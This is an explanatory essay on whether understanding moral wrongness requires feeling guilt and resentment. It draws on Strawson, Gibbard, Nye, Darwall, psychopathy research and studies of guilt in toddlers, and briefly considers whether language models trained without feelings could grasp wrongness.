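# Learning moral rules without guilt or resentment: children, people who lack these feelings, and artificial agents

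## What guilt, resentment and blame are, and what the question asks

Children learn moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, among people who react when someone breaks them. The victim resents being hit, a parent scolds, and sooner or later the child who did it feels guilty. Many philosophers and psychologists think these reactions do more than enforce the rule, because children come to understand what a moral wrong is by having such feelings and encountering them in others. On this view, a learner who never had these feelings could pick up the right words and behaviour but would at most imitate that understanding. The view therefore bears on whether people who seem to feel little or no guilt understand moral wrongs. More recently, the same question has arisen for artificial systems, which answer moral questions fluently but were not brought up in this way.

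Two five-year-olds, Nadia and Joel, both say that hitting is wrong. If Nadia hit her brother, she would feel bad afterwards even if nobody had seen, but Joel wouldn't feel bad if he did the same. Joel lacks guilt. The harder question is whether he also means less than Nadia does by "wrong", or means the same thing and doesn't mind doing wrong.

### Strawson's reactive attitudes

Much of the vocabulary for this discussion comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) is about free will, and whether blame still makes sense if earlier causes fix everything people do. Strawson approached this question by looking at how people respond to injuries from those they deal with. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident, while trying to help you, or out of contempt. But the contemptuous act will bring a kind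 and degree of resentment that the accident will not, because resentment depends on the attitude that the act shows towards you.

Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes: reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. Gratitude is one of them. Resentment is a response to ill will towards oneself, indignation to ill will towards someone else, and guilt to one's own ill will. He thought these attitudes rest on a single demand, that people show each other a reasonable degree of regard, and that making this demand is the same thing as being prone to the attitudes. He also thought that human beings have these attitudes together. Anyone who had some of them fully developed and no trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint". Joel casts some doubt on this, since it is easy to imagine him furious at being hit and untroubled by hitting. Strawson relied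 on what he called commonplaces and did not look for such children.

Resentment can lapse because of something about the act or something about the person. "He didn't know" and "he couldn't help it" concern the act. They show that the injury did not express ill will, but they leave the person as answerable as before. "He's only a child" and a plea of severe delusion concern the person, and they lead us to stop making the usual demand of him, for a time or for good. Pleas about the act are now called excuses and pleas about the person exemptions, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces to the philosopher Gary Watson. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives a case that shows how an excuse can turn into an exemption. A stranger on a bus stamps on your toe, and you stop resenting it when you learn that the movement was a tic caused by Tourette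 syndrome. If you regarded everything the stranger ever did in the same way, as you regard the weather, you would no longer be treating the stranger as a moral agent.

Strawson calls this second stance the objective attitude. When we take it, we see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. We can feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness, and Strawson adds that we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with the person. In the ordinary stance, the participant attitude, we see the other person as a party to a relationship, someone we can argue with and resent. We can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults, to rest from the strain of involvement or out of curiosity, though Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up for long.

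Young children do not fit neatly into either stance. Strawson counted them among those who are not yet full parties to moral life, but he noticed that parents cannot treat them purely as objects of training, because they are becoming able to hold reactive attitudes and to be fit targets for them. Parents therefore compromise, and their treatment of the child keeps shifting towards the adult relationship as rehearsals of these attitudes gradually become real ones. Nadia has had training and something close to real blame at the same time, so watching her grow up will not easily show which of them taught her what "wrong" means.

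Philosophers also disagree about what role the feelings play in Strawson's account. On Watson's reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, no independent fact about who is responsible underlies the practice of resenting and blaming, and the idea of responsibility has to be understood through that practice. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, bases a different reading on Strawson's neglected replies to critics. In a 1995 reply, Strawson listed what it takes to act responsibly and did not include resentment. The person must, among other things, have known what he was doing, been under no overwhelming compulsion, and had the means and the opportunity to do otherwise. De Mesel concludes that the reactive attitudes explain why people have the concept of responsibility but are not among the conditions for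 applying it. If that is right, Joel might correctly apply a concept that human beings would never have had without resentment.

Some recent accounts weaken the link further by treating resentment as partly made up of thoughts. The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whom the encyclopedia discusses, holds that resenting someone partly consists of thinking that their act showed an objectionable pattern of concern and that they deserve to suffer for it. Joel could presumably think both things about another child without anger. Much of the dispute is about whether he would then understand the wrong or only be reciting what angry people think.

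### Knowing, understanding and being moved

"Joel doesn't get it" is ambiguous, and arguments about moral learning often depend on the ambiguity. It might mean that Joel doesn't know which acts are wrong, in the sense that he can't correctly sort acts into forbidden and permitted. It might mean that he doesn't understand what kind of fault a moral wrong is, why hitting is one, or what follows from it for blame, excuse and repair. Or it might mean that he has no motive of his own to avoid hitting when no reward or penalty is at stake.

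Suppose Joel has memorised the rules and always gives the right answer when asked about hitting, biting and pushing. Then a boy swings round with a heavy bag and knocks over a girl he had not seen. Joel wants the boy sent to sit in the corner, because that is what happens to people who knock others over. The excuse "He didn't see her" means nothing to Joel, and he thinks the boy should apologise to the teacher, since it is the teacher who minds. Joel more or less knows which acts are wrong, but he understands very little. His response to the excuse shows this clearly, because nobody can handle excuses without some idea of what the rule is for.

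At fifteen, the same boy can easily explain why the accident was different, why the girl would have been right to resent a deliberate shove, and why she would have been owed an apology. The next day, with no adults about, he shoves a smaller boy off a seat he wants and thinks no more of it. He seems to understand the rule without being moved by it, which is also how many people describe psychopathy, a personality condition marked by a lack of guilt and empathy. Someone who thinks that understanding requires guilt will reject this description and say that his explanations are only more skilful copying. The case cannot settle that dispute by itself, but it does show that good behaviour and good explanations are separate pieces of evidence, and that a learner can supply one without the other.

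Nadia's feelings do not guarantee the rest either. At two she would stop hitting when the other child cried, because the crying upset her. Her motive was her own, but she did not yet understand what a wrong was. At five she may feel guilty about a cup she broke by accident, and so treat it as a wrong when it was not. Guilt is also not needed for a motive of one's own, since a boy who likes his friends and does not want them hurt may have one without ever having felt remorse.

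### Guilt and the feelings near it

If Joel behaves well while the teacher is in the room, he may be afraid of the teacher. Fear of punishment is about what will happen to oneself, and it fades once there is no chance of being caught. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, point out that a son who falls short of his parents' standards can dread their anger or disappointment without feeling shame. He would feel ashamed or guilty only if he shared their judgment. This condition is hard for moral education to meet, because parents cannot impose agreement the way they can impose a penalty.

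Shame is harder to separate from guilt. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* follows the usual method, which is that people blame themselves in shame ("I am bad") and their behaviour in guilt ("I did a bad thing"). Miceli and Castelfranchi think this is too simple, because people also feel guilty for being cowardly or selfish. On their account, a person who feels guilty sees himself as responsible for harm, as someone able and willing to cause it, while a person who feels ashamed sees himself as falling short of what he would like to be. This is why people can be ashamed of their looks, even though nobody blames them for how they look.

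An experiment on guilt and shame gives this proposal mixed support. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, told participants that they were each one of four people estimating numbers of dots, and that mistakes would give a stranger (who did not exist) an electric shock. They varied the strength of the shock and the number of others who had also got it wrong, let participants pay compensation, and asked afterwards about their feelings. Stronger shocks raised guilt much more than shame, with regression coefficients of 0.74 and 0.23, and guilt was about twice as strongly linked as shame to the amount people paid. These results fit the idea that guilt is about harm done to someone. But bearing more of the responsibility raised shame more than guilt (0.93 against 0.57), although Miceli and Castelfranchi's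 account links responsibility to guilt. The design may partly explain this, because the participant with the most responsibility was also the only one of four to fail at an easy-sounding task, which is embarrassing regardless of who gets the shock.

Regret is the broadest of these feelings and needs no victim. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor. Half read that they tripped over the shoes in the night and broke a foot; the other half read that their mother did. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt was 5.32 for their own injury and 7.76 for their mother's. Average regret was 6.28 and 7.16, a difference that chance could explain. In a second study, about leaving a bicycle unlocked, the wish to apologise was 2.00 on a scale from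 0 to 5 when the stolen bicycle was their own and 4.64 when it was their mother's. These are ratings of imagined events, and people also reported some guilt for harm that touched only themselves. But the wish to apologise still helps distinguish guilt from regret. If Joel hits a friend and loses a party invitation as a result, he may bitterly regret the blow without ever feeling that he owes the friend anything.

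Empathy is different again, and the word covers two abilities. Affective empathy is sharing or responding to what another person feels, and cognitive empathy is knowing what they feel. *Empathic Disequilibrium in Autistic Traits and CU Traits* (Georgiou, Shalev and colleagues, 2026) measured both in children aged four to ten through parents' answers. One item for affective empathy is "Seeing another child sad makes my child feel sad", while a cognitive item asks whether the child has trouble understanding other people's feelings. A question about whether the child feels guilty after doing wrong rightly belongs to a different questionnaire. Nadia can be sad with a friend whose dog has died and have nothing to feel guilty about. Joel may read faces very well, and a bully who knows exactly what will hurt has cognitive empathy.

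### What the question asks of machines and of people

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learn in a quite different way. A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, it predicts each next word or piece of a word in huge amounts of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Since people write that hitting is wrong, the model comes to write it too. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples or documents they have chosen. They also use reward training, in which a scoring program rates the model's answers and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring program has often learned from human ratings what people prefer. These later stages, called "post-training", have become more important, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*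 describes improvements in AI as increasingly due to them. No step requires the model to feel anything. In Strawson's terms, the training is an almost pure case of the objective attitude, although the text used in the first stage comes from people who resented, apologised and forgave.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgement rests on feeling, a view called sentimentalism, or on reason, a view called rationalism. The sentimentalists David Hume and Adam Smith looked for the foundations of morality in sympathy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*. If rationalism is right, a being that could reason well enough about how to treat others could judge rightly whatever it felt.

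A sentimentalist will doubt that Joel or a language model understands wrongness, while a rationalist will want to hear their reasoning before deciding. Both can agree that human children usually learn through guilt and blame. But most children also learn to add on their fingers, and fingers are not part of what addition is. To show that Joel cannot understand what he says, one would have to show that the feelings are part of the idea of wrongness itself, not just that Nadia came to understand it by feeling guilty.

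## Whether the idea of wrongness contains guilt and resentment

Thoughts about guilt and resentment might be part of the idea of wrongness, as the thought of repayment is part of the idea of a debt. If so, nobody could have the idea without those thoughts, however they learned it. Strawson seems to have believed something like this. In a passage that Miller (2014) quotes in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, he wrote that we can recover all that we mean by desert, guilt, condemnation and justice only by attending to the reactive attitudes. He offered no definition, though, and philosophers who have tried to supply one often start from John Stuart Mill.

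### From punishment to fitting guilt

Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) defends the view that happiness is the test of right and wrong. But nearly everyone could do more for other people's happiness, and it seems harsh to call every shortfall wrong. In chapter 5 Mill therefore separated doing wrong from failing to do what is best. He wrote that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, by the law, by other people's opinion or, if by neither, "by the reproaches of his own conscience". *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* calls the other shortfalls "simple inexpediency". They are often failures to help people who have no acknowledged claim on us. For example, Nadia deserves some punishment if she takes her brother's sweets, but nobody thinks she deserves any for keeping her own sweets while a stranger's child walks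 past, even though sharing them could have made the world slightly happier.

Because Mill says "ought", an act can be wrong by his test even if the wrongdoer's conscience is silent, as long as it ought to reproach him. So Joel does wrong when he hits someone, whatever he feels. He may even be able to think that he does wrong, if he can think that people's consciences ought to reproach them for hitting.

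The American philosopher Allan Gibbard put feelings where Mill had put punishment. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, sets out the two steps of the definition in Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). An act is wrong just when the agent would be to blame for it if he were responsible, and he is to blame just when guilt on his part, and resentment or anger on the part of other people, would be rational. Put together, they give this:

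*An act is wrong if and only if, supposing the agent were responsible for it, it would make sense for the agent to feel guilty about it and for other people to be angry with the agent for it.*

Gibbard explains "rational" as "makes sense", and later writers say "fitting" or "warranted". A feeling is fitting when the act itself is a good reason for it. If a bully threatened to hurt Nadia unless she felt guilty about her red coat, she would have a reason to want to feel guilty, but the guilt would not fit anything she had done. The definition concerns which feelings are fitting, not which feelings an act will cause. Joel may know exactly what makes his teacher angry and think he is allowed to hit as long as he accepts her anger. But moral rules, as Sinnott-Armstrong remarks in criticising Gibbard, are not like the rules of a car park, where anyone who pays the fee may park.

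The best argument for defining wrongness in terms of fitting guilt and anger is that it explains how people can disagree about morality at all. Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, lists things that people have thought wrong in themselves, among them harming others, failing to prevent harm, cloning, swearing, certain sexual practices and neglect of religious duties. These acts have no obvious feature in common. "Wrong" can't simply mean "harmful", because someone who says that swearing is wrong although it hurts nobody may be mistaken but isn't misusing the word. Nye argues that people who make these judgments all regard guilt and anger as fitting responses to the acts. He rejects the alternative that "wrong" has no definition, because it would leave unexplained what moral judgments have in common with judgments about which desires, beliefs and other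 feelings are reasonable.

### Demands and who may make them

R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) starts from a more everyday idea, holding someone to an expectation. A mother may predict that her son will be late and still hold him to coming home on time. For Wallace, she does so if she is liable to feel resentment or indignation when he is late, or if she believes that such a feeling would be appropriate. A mother too tired to be angry can still meet the second condition. Wallace then asks whom it is fair to treat in this way. According to the philosopher Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, Wallace answers that it is fair to treat people with normal powers of self-control this way, and that someone is responsible because it is fair to hold them responsible.

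Stephen Darwall puts more weight on the demand that such feelings carry. Miller retells his example of a man standing on your foot. Your pain gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so, and the man is special only because he can do it so easily. If you tell him to get off, you give him a further reason, addressed to him as the person hurting you. Suppose that staying on your foot would create such a shocking spectacle that two other people would stop hurting their own victims. Concern for pain in general might then give him a reason to stay, but your demand would still give him a reason to get off.

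Darwall calls reasons of this kind second-personal. They involve four ideas: the authority to make a demand, a legitimate demand, a reason to comply with it, and accountability to someone for complying. He thinks that each idea implies the others and that none can be derived from ideas outside this set. For example, even if holding people accountable for something were very useful, it would not follow that they were accountable for it. Darwall's later essay, *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts* (2022), joins this picture to Gibbard's definition. On the combined account, an act is wrong if there is reason to blame someone who does it without an excuse, and blame "comes with an RSVP", meaning that it calls for an answer. The younger Joel thought that a boy who had knocked a girl over should apologise to the teacher, so he had not grasped whom the boy might have to answer to.

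### From the concept to the learner

We can use a definition of this kind to state the case against Joel as an argument. Suppose that he is unable to feel guilt, not just slow to feel it.

1. To judge an act wrong is to judge that, unless the agent has an excuse, guilt would be fitting for the agent and resentment or indignation for others.
2. So nobody understands wrongness without understanding what guilt and resentment are and what makes them fitting.
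3. Nobody understands guilt or resentment without being able to feel it.
4. Joel is unable to feel guilt.
5. So Joel does not understand wrongness. At most, he repeats what other people say about it.

The definitions support the first premise, and the second follows if people who use the word competently have at least an unspoken grasp of its definition. But nothing in Mill, Gibbard, Wallace or Darwall establishes the third. Joel might understand what guilt is, and when people ought to feel it, without being able to feel it himself, just as a bankrupt person who will never repay anyone can understand what a debt is.

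On an older kind of sentimentalism, a moral judgment is itself a feeling, so people who lack the feeling cannot make the judgment. David Hume wrote, in a passage that *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation* quotes, that you will never find what is bad in an act until you look into your own breast and find "a sentiment of disapprobation". On Gibbard's definition, by contrast, the judgment is a thought about whether a feeling would be fitting, and people often think a feeling would be fitting when they do not have it. For example, someone numb with shock after a death may think that she ought to be grieving.

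Nye describes a speaker who applies the label "wrong" to exactly the acts that we call wrong, but thinks that this has no bearing on what anyone should feel obliged to do, and so has no tendency to feel obliged. Nye says that this speaker would not really mean wrong by "wrong". Another speaker applies the label only to acts that we think permissible, but considers it fitting to feel obliged to avoid them. We can understand her as holding strange moral views. The two cases make a strong argument that sorting acts correctly is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding wrongness. They do not show that the feeling is needed or settle the question about Joel, because the first speaker lacks both the feeling and the thought that it would be fitting, while Joel, at fifteen, lacks only the feeling.

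Gibbard has his own reason for doubting that believing an act is wrong can be wholly separate from moral feeling. On his view, to think that a feeling makes sense is to accept norms about when to have it, and people who accept a norm usually let it guide them. In *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard (2022) suggests that perhaps nobody really believes it would be wrong to cut an article out of a library journal unless something guides them towards feeling obliged not to. Sinnott-Armstrong had already offered a counterexample to this sort of view. He could believe that he is morally required to declare his betting income, be sure that he will neither be caught nor feel guilty, and have no motive at all to declare it. This seems an ordinary state of mind. Gibbard also makes the milder claim that people who are convinced they must feel obliged, but do not, are in a contradictory state, like someone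 who thinks that everyone will die except himself. But that person still knows what death is, so if Joel is contradictory in the same way, his fault is not a failure to understand what wrongness is.

### The colour-blind speaker

Another defence of the third premise is that some things can be known only by experiencing them. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man. Ramirez quotes him in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*. Cleckley thought that goodness, evil and love had no real meaning for this patient, and that the patient could repeat the words and say he understood them but had no way of discovering that he did not.

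Colour-blind people mean something when they use colour words. Imagine a woman who has only ever seen greys. She can learn which things are red from friends, labels and a device that measures light. She can know that orange is between red and yellow, and that colours are hard to tell apart at dusk. If she calls a green tomato red, she is wrong about its colour, which she could not be if the word meant nothing when she used it. But she does not know what red looks like, and she depends on people who do. If everyone lost their colour vision, their devices could still pick out the same range of light, but people would no longer see why that range deserved a name.

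Gibbard says much the same about someone who uses "must" without seeing that it has any bearing on what to do. Such a speaker may take the word to stand for some property that other people care about. He would then be missing the point, and the word's meaning for him would depend on its meaning for the rest of us. So there is a middle ground between parroting and full understanding, where a speaker can use a word with its ordinary meaning and say true things with it, but only because other people understand it better.

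It is less clear that Joel is in this position, because wrongness rests on reasons and colour does not. The colour-blind woman cannot reason her way to the colour of a flower that nobody has described to her. But suppose that a boy secretly films a classmate crying and posts the film online, and that Joel has never heard of anyone doing this. Without hearing what other people think, he can still work out that it humiliates her, that she never agreed to it, that posting it by accident would have been different, and that the boy owes an apology to her and not to the school.

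*Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham, 2011) compares moral judgment to seeing what a drawing depicts. Certain brain injuries leave people unable to see a drawing as a drawing of anything. A person with such an injury could in principle use a rule book that listed common objects as positions on a grid, and correctly infer that certain lines depict a tree. Other people simply see the tree, and the book would have to be very long to cover more than a few standard pictures. Denham, developing ideas of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, thinks that moral judgment is normally more like seeing the tree than inferring it, and that responding to other people is part of how we see what morality requires.

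This is a better model of what a learner without feeling might be missing. It gives a reason to expect trouble with unusual cases, which the rules don't cover but where other people see at once what is wrong. But the man with the rule book has seen trees and knows that other people see them in drawings, so he arguably understands what it is for a drawing to depict a tree and lacks only the usual way of telling when one does.

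### Whether guilt already contains the thought of wrongdoing

If you ask Nadia why she feels guilty, she will probably say that she did something wrong. This is a problem for Gibbard because he defines wrongness in terms of guilt. If feeling guilty is feeling bad because you believe you did wrong, you must already understand wrongness to understand guilt. Gibbard accepted that his account would be circular if "we must understand moral judgments already" to say what guilt and anger are (quoted in Sinnott-Armstrong). Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson pressed this objection in 1994.

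One reply is that people can feel guilty without believing that they did wrong. Nye's example is a man who knocks over a friend's lamp despite taking every care. He feels guilty, but he does not think that he or anyone else who did the same would deserve reproach. The paper *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* holds that such guilt is common and that the usual philosophical account cannot easily explain it. One of its cases closely resembles Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who hits a child who has run into the road. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret", which some distinguish from guilt but the paper treats as a kind of guilt. Defenders of the usual account can also weaken their claim and say that guilt requires only an impression of having done wrong, which may persist against one's better judgment. Nye answers that the man with the lamp need not have even that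 impression, though it is hard to see how anyone could check this.

Gibbard also tried to describe guilt without mentioning wrongness. He describes it as a state that people typically enter after doing the kinds of act that a culture treats as central examples of being at fault. They have a guilty manner and are inclined to apologise and make amends. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that moral vegetarians say they feel guilty after eating meat, although their culture does not treat this as a central example and they have nobody to apologise to. They seem to call the feeling guilt because they believe they did wrong. Gibbard can answer that people who have learned the feeling from central cases may extend it to other cases. Sinnott-Armstrong's second example is harder to answer. Where he grew up, putting the fork on the right of the plate was a standard example of a fault, and one needs a moral judgment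 to see that it was only a fault of etiquette.

For the question about learners, whether guilt or the idea of wrongness comes first matters more than whether the definition is circular. If guilt contains the belief that one has done wrong, children must have some grasp of wrongness before they can feel guilty, so guilt cannot first teach it to them. The objection would then count more against the view that understanding comes from guilt than against Gibbard. If Gibbard is right, a child could first feel distress at something she has done and an urge to put it right, and build the idea of a wrong out of that. The feeling and the idea might also develop together, as children learn about buying and selling together. A definition of either would then be circular, but it could still correctly describe how they are connected.

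### Wrong acts that deserve no blame

A man whose grief is fresh screams at a friend who has come to offer condolences. It was wrong to treat the friend like that, but his grief excuses him, so he is not to blame. Gibbard used a case of this kind in 1990 to show that "wrong" and "blameworthy" differ in meaning. That is why he defines "wrong" on the supposition that the agent is responsible, and why Darwall adds "lacking excuse". These conditions may make the definitions circular, because the obvious way to explain an excuse is as something that removes blame for a wrong act, which uses the word being defined. Gibbard now thinks this problem can probably be solved. One possible solution uses Strawson's idea that an excuse shows the absence of ill will.

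Nye thinks the trouble is that guilt and anger are about what someone has already done, but people also need the idea of wrongness when they are deciding what to do. On his definition, to judge an act wrong is to judge it fitting for the agent to feel obliged not to do it. He follows Richard Brandt in describing this feeling as the one you have when you see someone in trouble and feel that you "just can't" leave her. It is not fear of feeling guilty later, because even if you had a pill that would prevent all guilt, the feeling would still move you to help her and would give you no reason to take the pill. The grieving man ought to have felt that he mustn't scream at his friend, even though neither guilt nor anger would be fitting afterwards.

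Gibbard has accepted this criticism and adopted Nye's definition, although he finds some cases puzzling. If you could save a group of people only by sacrificing your daughter, he thinks you should perhaps feel obliged to sacrifice her, yet should not feel guilty afterwards if you saved her instead.

This change affects the argument about Joel because the definition no longer includes resentment. A person who felt bound not to hurt others, but never resented being hurt, could therefore have the whole idea of wrongness. Guilt is still involved, because Nye describes the feeling of obligation as an aversion tinged with guilt. But it would be found in what a child feels when she is about to hit another child, as well as in what she feels once the other child is crying.

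### Wrongness as a matter of reasons

Rationalists think feelings do not belong in the definition of wrongness. Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to act on a principle you could not rationally want everyone to follow. For example, a man who makes a promise he does not intend to keep relies on a trust that would disappear if everyone did the same. Any being that can reason could follow this argument, whatever it feels.

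Smith's rationalist account of responsibility reverses Wallace's explanation. It is correct to hold people responsible because they are responsible, and whether they are responsible depends on facts about them. Someone who causes harm is responsible if he had a decisive reason not to and did it because he failed to use his capacity for self-control. For Smith, whether he had that capacity depends on what would happen in slightly different circumstances. Joel could easily have paused and thought better of shoving the smaller boy off his seat, whereas a boy whose arm shot out in a seizure could not have. On this view, resentment is a response to a fault that exists whether or not anyone resents it, much as fear is a response to danger, and a fearless person can learn what danger is.

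This leaves open what makes a fault a moral one. A man who bets his savings on a lame horse has a decisive reason not to and could have stopped himself, but he has been foolish and need not have wronged anyone. Adding moral reasons is not enough to make an act wrong, as Darwall shows with an example. Two people agree that moral reasons favour making a huge personal sacrifice to help strangers. One thinks that we must always do the most good, and says that it would be wrong to refuse. The other says that the sacrifice goes beyond duty. They understand each other, so "it would be wrong to refuse" must mean more than "moral reasons favour doing it". Darwall says that they disagree about whether someone who refused without an excuse would deserve blame. According to Miller, Darwall also thinks that Kant tried to derive demands and accountability from a person's own deliberation, without assuming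 them at the start. Someone reasoning alone might find rules for himself without finding that anyone else may hold him to them.

A rationalist can accept all this and still leave out the feelings. He can say that an act is wrong when the victim is entitled to demand that the agent not do it and, if he does it without excuse, to demand an explanation and an apology. Joel can think that. Strawson would object that making such a demand is the same thing as being prone to resentment and similar feelings. But a referee holds players to the rules without resenting them. The comparison is imperfect, since a foul need not wrong anybody and a penalty is not blame, but it does suggest that people can hold each other to a demand without anger. Anger seems to add force to the demand, but it is hard to say what it adds to the meaning.

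### What each view predicts about learners

None of the definitions establishes that only people who can feel guilt understand wrongness. This might still be true of humans if they can learn what guilt is only by feeling it. If so, people who had never felt guilt would fail to understand wrongness, as well as fail to behave well. They would misjudge excuses and unfamiliar acts and treat an apology as just a penalty, however intelligent or well taught they were. Neil Levy's argument that psychopaths never grasp what is distinctive about moral wrongs bears on this possibility.

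The definitions better support the claim that learners must understand guilt and resentment, whether or not they feel them. If that is right, mistakes about wrongness should go with mistakes about when these feelings are fitting, not with a lack of feeling. Joel at fifteen should judge excuses as well as Nadia, and better than she did at five, when she felt guilty about breaking a cup by accident. He could do this and still shove the smaller boy, if he lacks a motive not to. Shaun Nichols holds that moral judgment depends on norms joined to feeling. His view predicts a subtler deficit, in which Joel knows the rules but treats them too much like rules of etiquette.

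Learners like the colour-blind woman should judge familiar cases well but do worse as other people's verdicts become harder to find. A group made up only of such learners should gradually lose its understanding of wrongness, because no member could correct the others. Language models may be learners of this kind, since they learned their moral words from people who felt guilt and resentment.

Rationalists predict that people will fail to understand wrongness where they fail to reason well. Another view is that wrongness is partly an idea about when resentment is fitting, so people must understand resentment but need not feel it. Both views allow that a clever person without guilt could grasp what is wrong with hitting. They differ over people who reason carefully about how to treat others but find anger and resentment hard to read. On the rationalist view, these people can understand wrongness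 fully, as Jeanette Kennett has argued that autistic people can. On the other view, they should know which acts to avoid and why those acts are bad for the victim, but be unsure when someone is to blame and to whom that person should apologise.

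## How children come to feel guilt and make a rule their own

Suppose Nadia, at two and a half, pulls a toy truck out of her younger brother's hands and he howls. The noise upsets her. Her father says, "He's crying because you took his truck," and she looks at her brother, goes quiet and gives it back. A year later, with no adult in the room, she reaches for another truck he is playing with and stops. She now keeps the rule without an adult watching, rewarding or threatening her, a change psychologists call internalisation.

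On a common view, guilt connects the two episodes. Her brother's distress upsets Nadia, she realises she caused it, and an adult makes sure she notices. She feels guilty and tries to put things right. Later, she holds back because she already feels some of the guilt that would follow. This process could fail early for Joel, if crying doesn't bother him, or late, if he knows he caused it but only wonders what his father will do.

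### Distress, and noticing that one caused it

Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and by their second birthday most children sometimes try to comfort people in distress, as Dahl and Srinivasan note in *Moral Development* (2026). Newborns may cry without any idea that someone else is unhappy, but toddlers respond to more than noise. In *Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking and Its Relation to Prosocial Behavior*, Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) showed children of 18 and 25 months an adult destroying or taking another adult's possessions while the victim kept a blank face. According to Vaish's later account in *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood*, children of both ages showed more concern for the victim than for a woman in a similar scene without harm, and afterwards they helped or comforted the victim more. Since she showed no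 distress, they must have responded to what had happened to her.

Vaish (2018), in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, follows the American psychologist Martin Hoffman in treating guilt as sympathy for a victim combined with awareness of having caused the harm. A bystander can also feel sympathy for the victim. Either part alone can lead a child to repair something. She may mend a doll because its owner is sad, or because she broke it and wants it whole again. Earlier studies found that two-year-olds who broke an adult's favourite doll often tried to fix it, but since either motive could explain this, it did not show that they felt guilty.

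Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016), in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, tried to separate these motives. Children played with a marble track close to a block tower that an adult said she had worked hard to build. As The Atlantic's *When Guilt Is Good* describes, the game was rigged so that a marble knocked part of the tower down, and the adult said "Oh no" in a mildly sad voice. The researchers varied whether the child or another adult seemed to have caused the fall, and whether the fall harmed anyone. The 64 three-year-olds did most to repair the damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. The 62 two-year-olds did more whenever the fall had harmed someone, whoever had caused it.

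The two-year-olds' looking behaviour showed that they, too, kept track of who had knocked the tower down. They may have felt something like guilt and not known what to do about it, so guilt does not necessarily begin between two and three.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, looked for such a feeling by measuring children's pupils, which widen with arousal. A toy train carried water to a man who wanted some for his toy animals. The man had secretly tampered with the track, so when either the child or another adult pressed the button that seemed to start the train, it fell over and spilled the water. Then either the child handed the man a paper towel, or another adult grabbed the towel just as the child reached for it. A figure of 7% means that the children's pupils were 7% wider at the end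 than at the start.

| Who caused the spill, and who helped | Three-year-olds (64 children) | Two-year-olds (64 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Child caused it, child helped | 1% | 2% |
| Child caused it, someone else helped | 7% | 7% |
| Adult caused it, child helped | 2% | 3% |
| Adult caused it, someone else helped | 3% | 3% |

Children who had caused the accident stayed aroused unless they themselves could help, while children who had only watched it did not seem to mind who helped, as long as somebody did. Vaish's review describes this effect as weaker in two-year-olds because their result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058, against 0.04 for the three-year-olds). But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the age groups (p = 0.77), and their averages are nearly the same. The claim that guilt first appears at age three therefore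 depends mostly on the tower experiment.

Neither experiment measured guilt itself, as Vaish acknowledges. When the water spilled in the train study, the man told whoever had started the train that they had hit the button too hard. A child who hears this and then loses her chance to help might worry about what the man thinks of her. Hepach and colleagues think she wants to repair the relationship, which is plausible, but fear of lasting disapproval would produce the same wide pupils. Children who had caused the spill were also no quicker to reach for the towel than children who had not.

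### What an adult's explanation adds

By about their first birthday, children are hitting other people more and more often, though they are also beginning to help them. Hoffman's theory, which he set out most fully in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), explains how parents can use a child's sympathy to change this. He estimated that parents press a young child to change her behaviour about fifty times a day, and he sorted their methods into three kinds. Power assertion is the use of force, threats and punishment. In love withdrawal, the parent shows anger or disappointment by ignoring the child or turning away. In induction, the parent points out how the child's act affected someone else, as Nadia's father did when he explained the crying.

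Hoffman thought that induction works in several steps. Nadia wants the truck and would prefer not to think about her brother, so her father first has to get her attention, which takes some pressure. His explanation then directs her attention to her brother's crying, which upsets her, and to her own act as its cause. Her distress for her brother becomes distress about what she did, which is guilt. After many such episodes, Nadia has learned a kind of script in which taking something leads to crying and then to feeling bad. She remembers the content of the explanation better than the occasions when her father gave it, so the thought eventually comes to her as her own. The next time she wants a truck, the script is activated, and the guilt in it gives her a motive to stop.

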